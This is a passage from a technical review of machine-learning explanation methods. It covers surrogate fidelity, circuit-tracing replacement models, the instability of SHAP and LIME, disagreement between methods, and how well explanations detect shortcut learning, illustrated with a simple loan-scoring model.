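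Students with higher fidelity to their teacher were not always more accurate. When teacher and student had the same design, students trained on little additional data were more accurate than their teacher, which is possible only if they failed to copy it. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a closer link between fidelity and accuracy when students had only a fraction of the teacher's data. The more distillation raised a student's agreement with its teacher, the more it raised the student's accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%.

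Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity. For images, distilled students resembled their teachers more than students trained on the correct labels did, but for language, the distilled students were often less similar to their teachers. Training on a model's outputs therefore does not reliably reproduce its internal activity.

Wang (2026) makes this point more generally in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*. Distillation trains the student to match only the outputs that its trainers chose to compare, on the inputs they chose. A student may therefore be as accurate as its teacher but differ in how confident it is, how it treats minority groups or how it handles an attack. Wang recommends that developers list the properties that matter for the intended use and measure the loss in each. For a surrogate used as an explanation, the list should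 include which inputs the output depends on.

### Stand-in language models

Researchers often cannot study a language model's internal activity because the company that owns it lets outsiders see only its outputs. They may study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They call the open model a surrogate, but it is not a copy distilled from the closed model, so any similarity between the two comes from their ordinary training.

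The main test used 3,270 of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about passages. For each question, the researchers recorded a model's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities for the two answers. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, to measure that sentence's importance. They compared two models by the squared correlation between their numbers, which ranges from 0, when one model's numbers don't help predict the other's, to 1, when they predict them perfectly.

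Over all pairs of models, the median agreement was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for the importance of sentences. Two models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences mattered. Measurement error does not explain this gap, since repeated measurements of sentence importance agreed at 0.913 or better. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median agreement on importance was 0.168.

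The gap nearly disappears, and then reverses, when the questions are divided up by their correct answer:

| Questions | Predictions | Importance of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

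Any two competent models have high log-odds for "yes" when the answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, so their log-odds correlate strongly over all the questions even if the models have little in common beyond knowing the answers. Among questions with the same answer, only finer differences in confidence remain, and the models agree on those much less. The last two rows need some caution because keeping only the questions that both models get right also narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues offer these rows as a diagnostic alongside the overall figures.

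They also looked at one pair in detail, using the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. In a third of the questions, a single sentence gave the strongest support to the answer. For these, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing a sentence by word overlap. For the remaining questions, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would be a good guide to GPT-4o.

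Similar internal activity was an even worse guide than similar answers. The open models' average attention to different parts of the text was nearly identical (median 0.904), but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences influenced another model's answer (median 0.002). Chlenski and colleagues therefore recommend testing a stand-in on the kind of claim it will support. An auditor can test claims about which sentences matter by removing sentences from the closed model's input too, as long as its owner reveals the probabilities of its answers. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their owners did not reveal these probabilities.

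### When a surrogate's structure is evidence

Whether a surrogate's structure reveals the original's depends on what someone wants to know about the original. Suppose the lender's surrogate is a tree that uses income and jobs but not address history. To conclude that the model ignores address history, the lender needs to compare the tree with the model on applicants who have the same income and jobs but different address histories. If a proof shows that the tree and the model give the same decision for every combination of the three features, address history cannot affect the model's decision. Agreement on past applicants does not support this conclusion.

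Testing a claim about how features combine requires comparing surrogates. The linear surrogate for the loan model cannot represent a product, so it would show income and jobs contributing separately whatever the original did. If the lender fitted a second surrogate that also included I·J, R² would rise from 0.67 to 1, showing that the effect of a job depends on income. Low fidelity can also be informative. Eshbaugh trained a network on data that followed the wavy curve x·sin(x), and the best linear surrogate had an R² of −0.01, correctly indicating that no straight line could describe what the network had learned.

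Neither comparison reveals the steps inside the model, because different steps can lead to the same outputs. Identifying the steps requires changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the effects match the surrogate's predictions.

### Replacement models in circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made checks of this sort on a surrogate for the inside of a language model. They wanted to follow the steps by which a model produces its next word. Each layer of such a model contains an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. The MLPs are hard to interpret because each of their units responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a much larger set of features.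 As in a sparse autoencoder, few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as the city of Copenhagen.

Swapping the substitute in for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best version had 10 million features and chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Although the test was fairly hard, using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, the replacement model was still far from a complete copy.

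The researchers therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes how this model preserves the original MLP outputs by adding back the transcoder's errors. The local model also keeps the original's attention fixed. Its output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but only because the researchers added the errors back, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

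Ameisen and colleagues used their local replacement model to calculate how strongly each feature should influence later ones. They then suppressed features in the original model and measured how the later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, which is good evidence that the predictions are useful, though not that every one is right.

Making the same change in the original and replacement models produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The errors grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the effects became less accurate than their directions. The replacement model is therefore a better guide to the next step of a computation than to a long chain of steps.

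The transcoder can also leave out steps. Its features can write directly to any later layer, so one early feature may replace a series of features in the original. When the researchers gave the model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This made the diagram much easier to read, but it hid the reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the separate transcoders showed. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler diagram is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

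Because the method keeps attention fixed, it also cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Ameisen and colleagues treat each path in a diagram as a hypothesis, and test the important ones by suppressing their features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as predicted. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since built their own versions of the method for open models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so outside researchers can run such tests themselves.

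## Why do explanations of the same prediction disagree or change?

Explaining the same prediction several times may produce different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German loan data. A neural network confidently rejected an applicant, and SHAP ranked loan size, existing credit lines and loan length as the most important features. A second run on the same network and applicant ranked three different features highest (savings, checking account and credit history).

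Random sampling inside SHAP caused the difference in this case. Explanations can also differ because the analyst chose another reference or setting, the input changed slightly, two methods measure different things, or two equally accurate models work differently. Only some of these differences are errors.

### Random sampling

LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so each run uses different copies and may produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) measured this by running LIME repeatedly on one case and counting how often it selected each feature. In *S-LIME* (2021), Zhou, Hooker and Wang did the same with a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 features. When they ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, using 1,000 altered copies and asking for the top five features each time, only three features appeared consistently.

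They also compared the feature lists from pairs of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The table gives averages over 20 runs for one tumour and for one patient in a second experiment, where a neural network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time. S-LIME is the researchers' own version of the method.

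| Features compared | LIME, tumour | S-LIME, tumour | LIME, sepsis | S-LIME, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

For the tumour, the same two features always ranked highest, but their order often changed. For the sepsis patient, LIME selected from 600 features, and even the top feature usually changed from run to run.

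S-LIME adds altered copies until the ranking is unlikely to change. If n copies leave a probability p that a fresh set would reverse two closely ranked features, and the analyst will accept a probability α, the number needed is about

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_α and Z_p are the points on a standard bell curve that leave α and p of the area above them. For example, if 1,000 copies leave a 20% chance of reversal and the analyst will accept 5%, S-LIME needs about 3,800 copies. When two features are equally important, as income and jobs are in the loan model, no number of copies can settle their order, so the program stops at a fixed limit.

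*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) again found LIME's stability poor, and found that it depended on the type of model. Across datasets, LIME's stability on one type of model had a correlation of only 0.43 with its stability on another, so an analyst who finds LIME stable on one model should recheck it on the next.

SHAP explanations vary because SHAP fills in unknown features with values from a sample of background cases, often only 100. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times with different samples on each of four datasets. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, which covers 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same neural network disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The scores themselves changed very little, and by the usual measure of distance between two lists of numbers, almost no pair of runs differed by more than the researchers' random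 benchmark. But people mostly read the order of the features, and small changes can reorder features that have similar scores.

Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread of results. A lender could report, for example, that savings ranked among the top three features in four of five runs. This can be slow. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs took about five days.

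### Surrogate trees

Sampling also affects surrogates. Each split in a decision tree uses the question that best separates the available cases. If two questions are nearly tied, a new sample can change which one is chosen, and all the questions below it may then change too. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) measured this by distilling one random forest into a tree 100 times, with newly generated cases each time. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases, and generating more cases hardly improved this. But their structures differed until the limit was raised to a million generated cases per question, when all 100 trees came out the same. High fidelity therefore did not show whether a tree's structure depended on chance.

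A second experiment distilled trees from a forest that diagnosed severe depression using an 88-item questionnaire. Even with up to 500,000 generated cases per question, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 repetitions.

Whether this matters depends on which splits change. A tree for the loan model, score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J, could split first on income (I) or on jobs (J). The two splits are equally good, and both trees make the same decision for every possible applicant. But a tree trained only on past applicants may by chance split on address history instead of jobs, and that tree is wrong about the model. Zhou and colleagues add that if a tree replaces the original model, it correctly explains the new decisions even if chance affected its splits. Reproducibility matters when someone uses the tree to learn about the original model.

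### The reference and other settings

Some differences remain however many samples the analyst takes. Consider Integrated Gradients for the successful loan applicant, with I = J = A = 1 and a score of 0.8. Two possible references give these results:

| Reference (I, J, A) | Importance of I | Importance of J | Importance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

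Both references have a score of 0.2, so both sets of numbers add up to 0.6. The first set comes from comparing the applicant with someone who has neither a high income nor a steady job, and it splits the 0.6 equally between income and job. The second comes from comparing the applicant with someone who has the same income but no steady job, so only the job can account for the difference. Both sets are correct, but an applicant who wants to know why a colleague on the same salary was refused needs the second.

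LIME also needs a reference to replace the parts of an image that it removes. *GLIME* (2023) compared six replacements: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour of the removed patch. The patch that LIME ranked first often changed with the replacement. The average Jaccard index for the top patch stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples, so extra sampling did not remove the disagreement.

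How an analyst prepares the data can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping numbers into ranges changed the scores from both SHAP and LIME. The fit of LIME's linear model stayed almost constant even though LIME's scores changed, so an analyst who checked only the fit would have missed the change.

The remedy is to choose a reference and settings that suit the question, and to state them with the result. For example, "a steady job contributed 0.6" is incomplete without "compared with an applicant who has the same income but no job".

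### Small changes to the input

Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. At (1.00, 1.01), the gradient gives x₁ an importance of 1 and x₂ an importance of 0. At (1.01, 1.00), these scores are reversed, although the output is 1.00 both times. A faithful account of the model's sensitivity has to change between these points, because the output depends on x₁ at the first and x₂ at the second.

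Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that the explanation of an image classifier's prediction can change even when the image looks the same. They took 512 photographs that a network had labelled correctly and changed each pixel by an amount too small to notice. They then compared importance maps, also called saliency maps, from before and after the change. After random changes, the 1,000 most important pixels in the two maps overlapped by less than 30% for all three methods tested. Changes designed to disrupt the map altered it more, without changing the label. One such change moved the focus of the map from a truck to a cloud above it.

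The reason lies in how the slopes themselves change. If δ is a small change to the input, then

change in the gradient ≈ H·δ

where H is the table of second derivatives, which records how each slope responds to each feature. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient never changes. In a network that reads thousands of pixels, many tiny effects can add up to a large change in the map.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) again found that imperceptible changes could transform a gradient map. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to such changes during training, made the maps much more robust. This is a reasonable remedy for developers who can still change the network, but it doesn't make explanations of the original network more stable.

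Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that the gradient correctly measured the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the maps differed because the network was fragile. This is still a problem for a doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy, because the map describes the effect of tiny changes to one exact image and may not apply to a nearly identical scan.

### Different methods

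Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often methods conflict and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about a prediction. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and in which direction. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures:

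- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations name.
- Rank agreement is the share that both name in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both name with the same direction of effect.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of chosen features that both explanations put in the same order.

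Suppose one explanation ranks income, job, age and another ranks job, income, age, and each feature has the same sign in both. Feature agreement is 1, pairwise rank agreement is 2/3, rank correlation is 0.5 and rank agreement is 1/3, so a report that two methods "agree" needs to name the measure it used.

The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients. They gave the sampling methods enough samples for the results to settle, so random variation should explain little of the disagreement. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Feature agreement, the overlap between the methods' top-five lists, was higher, but the data had only seven features, so any two lists must share at least three. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the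 same position. Results for images depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) when they scored pixels.

In the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. This may be because they measure different things, which can produce the same pattern even in a linear model. For the score 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, the gradient gives 2 and 1, ranking x₁ first, while Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives 2 and 5, ranking x₂ first. The gradient measures each feature's effect per unit, and Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed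 to this score, so the methods can disagree without either being wrong. Krishna and colleagues suggest another cause, which may apply to some networks: disagreement may increase with a model's complexity because each method goes wrong in its own way.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0% of the pairs that included that method. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and about another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying because it favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are accurate.

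Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper reports that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, but this figure represents only 12 of these 14 people.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because choosing between them means choosing between sets of mathematical conditions. This is right if nobody has said what the explanation is for. But if an analyst wants to know, say, how far the model's score would fall without a steady job, running the model can show which method answers that question better.

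*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes instead to train the model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting for how much agreement to require. This could help if it produces a simpler model, for which the different quantities the methods measure are similar. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, as the tests on GPT-2's internal features showed, and this approach doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

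### Equally accurate models

Breiman used the name Rashomon effect for the fact that many models can predict equally well while working differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the best. The loan model has an average loss of 0.16. With a tolerance of 5%, the set would include every model with a loss of up to 0.168, and so it would include the one that uses address history instead of jobs:

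score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·A

A faithful explanation should attribute scores to jobs in the original model and to address history in the second. If the lender retrains and gets the second model, the explanations should change even though every past applicant's score stays the same.

Hwang and colleagues varied the random seed for training while keeping SHAP's settings fixed, then kept the training seed fixed and varied SHAP's sampling. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling did on the two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, but resampling changed them more on the two with about 45,000 cases. An analyst can use the same comparison to decide whether to work on stabilising the model or the explanation. For language models, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares each retrained model's explanation with the average of the others'.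 On a simple task that depended on one word, the explanations were almost identical across retrained models.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that explanations should help developers choose between such models. They therefore want explanations to differ when models use different mechanisms, and to stay the same when models differ only on unrealistic inputs. When testers use Krishna and colleagues' six measures to compare an explanation with a linear model's coefficients, the same explanation can get a perfect score for two models that weigh the features differently, which works against the first aim.

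AXE, their own test on real cases, can distinguish models whose predictions differ on some of those cases. It cannot distinguish the two loan models, because they agree on every past applicant. The requirement to reflect different mechanisms conflicts here with the requirement to ignore unrealistic inputs, because the models differ only on inputs that are not in the files.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

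The lender's statement that a steady job would lead to approval holds only for the current model. If the lender switches to the model that uses address history, an applicant with a high income and a short address history can get a steady job and still score 0.2.

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) tested whether counterfactuals generated from one network still worked on others. The researchers trained 100 networks with one training case removed each time and 100 that started from different random numbers, then recorded how often the counterfactuals failed to get the intended prediction.

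One remedy is to look for changes that would produce the desired decision under many models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires the average probability of that decision, across a group of models, to reach a level γ. Suppose the group consists of the two loan models and γ is 0.7. With a steady job alone, the applicant scores 0.8 on one model and 0.2 on the other, so the average is 0.5, which is below γ. With a steady job and a long address history, the applicant scores 0.8 on both. This advice works under either model, but the applicant has to do more, and it is no longer the smallest change that would get the desired decision from the current model. A lender could give both pieces of advice and label which is the smallest change and which works under both models.

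*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six methods designed to produce explanations that survive retraining, and two ordinary ones, across eight kinds of model change. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change. Guarantees that covered small adjustments to a model's parameters were a poor guide to what would happen after retraining. The researchers also warn that a robustness score should be read alongside the size of the proposed changes and the share of people for whom the method found any explanation, because a method can look robust by proposing drastic changes or leaving out difficult cases.

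### Stability is not faithfulness

Reducing the variation in explanations can make them less accurate. In the extreme case, a method that returned the same scores for every model and input would be perfectly stable but useless. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a version of LIME that uses existing training cases instead of random copies. Repeated runs agree, but the linear model may be a bad approximation where few training cases are nearby.

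Hwang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in SHAP. A common shortcut replaces the background cases with a few typical ones found by K-means, which groups similar cases. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also changed the reference against which SHAP explained each prediction. For a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed from those computed with all the background cases by more than the random benchmark in 89% of comparisons. With random samples of 100 background cases, the figure was 6%.

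A change in an explanation is evidence of an error only if the model behaviour it describes has stayed the same. When two near-identical inputs get different importance scores, the analyst can change the highest-ranked features of each input and rerun the model. If the outputs respond as each explanation implies, both explanations are right and the model's behaviour changes sharply between the two inputs. If the outputs respond in the same way for both inputs, at least one explanation is wrong.

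### Averaging several explanations

Averaging is a good way to reduce the variation caused by random sampling. If several SHAP runs estimate the same quantity with different background samples, their average is usually closer to that quantity than the estimate from a single run. The spread across runs is still worth reporting, because two features may remain too close to rank.

Averaging Integrated Gradients scores over references gives the correct scores for a comparison with all of those references, each counted equally. The loan applicant's two sets of scores average to 0.15 for income and 0.45 for a steady job. These averages are less useful to someone who wanted one of the original comparisons.

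*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of an image makes them easier to interpret. The average describes the model's behaviour around the image. For the model that returns the smaller of two nearly equal numbers, the average would give each number about half the credit, which hides that only one of them affects the output at any given point.

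Averages of different methods are much harder to justify. For the loan applicant, the gradient's scores for income and jobs, 0.6 each, correctly predict the effect of losing one of them, and the Integrated Gradients scores, 0.3 each, correctly predict the effect of losing both. The averages, 0.45 each, predict a fall of 0.45 for losing one and 0.9 for losing both, when the real fall is 0.6 in both cases. Averaging can also hide a conflict that deserves attention. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusal in another. If the two scores were equal in size, their average would be zero, and the bankruptcy would seem not to matter.

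Averaging explanations across equally accurate models can produce an explanation that fits none of them. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 0.3 each to income and jobs for one loan model, and 0.3 each to income and address history for the other. The average gives 0.3 to income and 0.15 each to jobs and address history, as if the lender's model used all three features. This would be correct only if the lender made its decisions by averaging the two models' scores.

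## Which tests are used at each stage of a model's life?

The choice of test depends on what someone has to decide and how much access they have to the model. A developer can inspect the parameters and retrain the model, an outside auditor may only be able to run it on chosen inputs, and an applicant who is turned down sees only the rejection letter.

| Stage | Decision | Suitable test | Sign of failure | Who can run it |
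|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Which records and features to use | Count how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs | Two features never differ, or an irrelevant cue predicts the outcome | Anyone with the data |
| Training and debugging | Whether to fix the model | Add or remove a suspected shortcut and rerun the model | The prediction follows the shortcut | Anyone who can run the model on altered inputs |
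| Validation before release | Whether to release it | Measure accuracy separately where the shortcut helps and where it misleads | Low accuracy in any group | Reviewers with labelled cases |
| Decisions about people | Which reasons to give | Change the named factors, alone and together, and rerun the model | The score does not respond | The lender, or a regulator with access |
| Monitoring | Whether to investigate or retrain | Vary the cases, the model and the explainer one at a time | The model behaves differently on the same cases | The operator |

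In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that the main users of explanations were engineers checking models before deployment. Feature importance was the most common method, and no interviewee reported deploying a method that explains a whole model, such as a global surrogate.

More recently, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature importance was still the most popular method, at 70.6%, but its users named 16 different techniques. More respondents chose a method for its ease of use (52.9%) than for the rigorous research behind it (29.4%). To check explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge and 35.3% used quantitative measures, while 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Comparison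 with expert knowledge tests whether an explanation is plausible. For example, the loan model, score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J, uses income (I) and jobs (J) but ignores address history (A). An expert who expects address history to matter would approve a false explanation that includes it.

About three-quarters of these respondents still found explanations moderately or significantly helpful, although people who like such tools may have been more willing to answer. But when Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in language software for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 73% reported low satisfaction with their current methods.

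### Data preparation

The easiest test is to count the combinations of feature values in the data before training a model. In the lender's files, A equals J for every past applicant, so a table of counts would show that two of the four combinations of J and A are empty. The lender would then know that its data cannot determine how a model treats someone with a steady job who has just moved house. It could collect such cases or leave A out.

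A similar count can reveal a cue that appears with only one label. An explanation of a later error may miss this cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images and often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. A heat map of such an error could not highlight the patch, because the patch was not in the picture. Tracing the prediction back to the training images revealed it.

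Importance maps are also a poor way to find wrong labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) reversed 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog pictures used to train an image classifier. They compared the map for a wrongly labelled picture with the map from a model trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means the two images are identical. A developer looking at the maps would probably not notice the wrong labels.

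### Debugging when the fault is known

Another planted fault was a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues put every bird on a picture of the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network assigned backgrounds with no animal to the matching class 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

They tested 15 importance methods on this network and concluded that the maps did identify the background, but their evidence was mixed. All the methods scored at least 0.78 for similarity to the expected map, but the researchers had weighted that map by each method's own output for the background alone. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a plain mask of the whole background. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08, although they were the two methods that beat random choice in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

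A third fault imitated a coding error that resets part of a trained network to random values. After the researchers reset the higher layers, several methods that change how signals pass backwards through the network, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps. A developer relying on those maps could miss the error.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and importance maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model; 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut; and 1, 2 and 1 for the one trained on wrong labels. The testers rejected the mislabelled model mainly because they could see that its predictions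 were wrong. They could not detect a shortcut this way if it gave correct answers on the cases they inspected.

### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

Developers usually do not know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained models to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

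To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, researchers in one study added the shortcut to pictures that lacked it and recorded how often the prediction switched to the associated class. This test did not use an explanation. The researchers called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

They then compared importance maps from the two kinds of model. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a map highlighting only the tag. But the sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

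On hand X-rays without the tag, the faulty and sound models' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers concluded that such maps would not alert a developer to the fault. By their own scale, though, values below 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three of the four methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. That would help most when a developer has a sound model for comparison, which is rare. Even then, a difference between the two maps would not identify the tag as the cause.

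In a second part of the study, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
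| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat more hesitant about the faulty model, but no group rejected it. The group shown influential training images was equally hesitant about the sound model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's concept scores rated the faulty model 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance, so it can only test for a shortcut someone already suspects.

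Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a newer controlled test in *Feature salience*, using 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures, so it gave no clue to the animal. The third had no watermark. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark to tell the animals apart. Their score on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

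The importance maps barely reflected this difference. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, whichever version the network had trained on. Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a clue or as noise explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps.

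Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones, lowered the watermark's importance scores under some methods, including Integrated Gradients. This fits the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the reference. If the reference is zero, pixels with high numbers tend to get high scores.

Some of the importance given to the harmless watermark may be faithful, because a network may have to process the watermark to see the animal underneath. The result is still a problem for debugging. In a well-known early success, researchers used importance maps to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues show that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut until someone removes it and reruns the model, though they do not show that the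 earlier discovery was wrong.

Combining many explanations can suggest which features to remove in a test. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each picture into labelled segments, such as sky or grass, and tabulates the average importance of each segment. This exposed planted shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, grouped the moments in sound recordings that explanations repeatedly highlighted and had people review the groups. They found, for example, a model that relied on laughter to detect applause. A developer can then test such a suspicion, in this case by removing the laughter and checking whether the model still detects applause.

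### Validation before release

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut if the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built datasets in which a cue, such as a watermark, matched the correct class in 98% of pictures. A model that used only the cue would be right 98% of the time overall, with 100% accuracy on the two groups of pictures where the cue matches the class and 0% on the two where it does not. Reviewers should measure accuracy on each group separately and reject the model if it does badly on any of them.

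Choosing between models by their accuracy on rare groups requires enough cases in those groups. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept their validation sets small, at 200 pictures, with only two in each rare group. Accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found it an unreliable basis for choosing between models. Labelling the groups was also difficult. They tried an automated tool, SpRAy, which sorts pictures by the similarity of their importance maps, but it worked poorly on complex shortcuts and very small groups.

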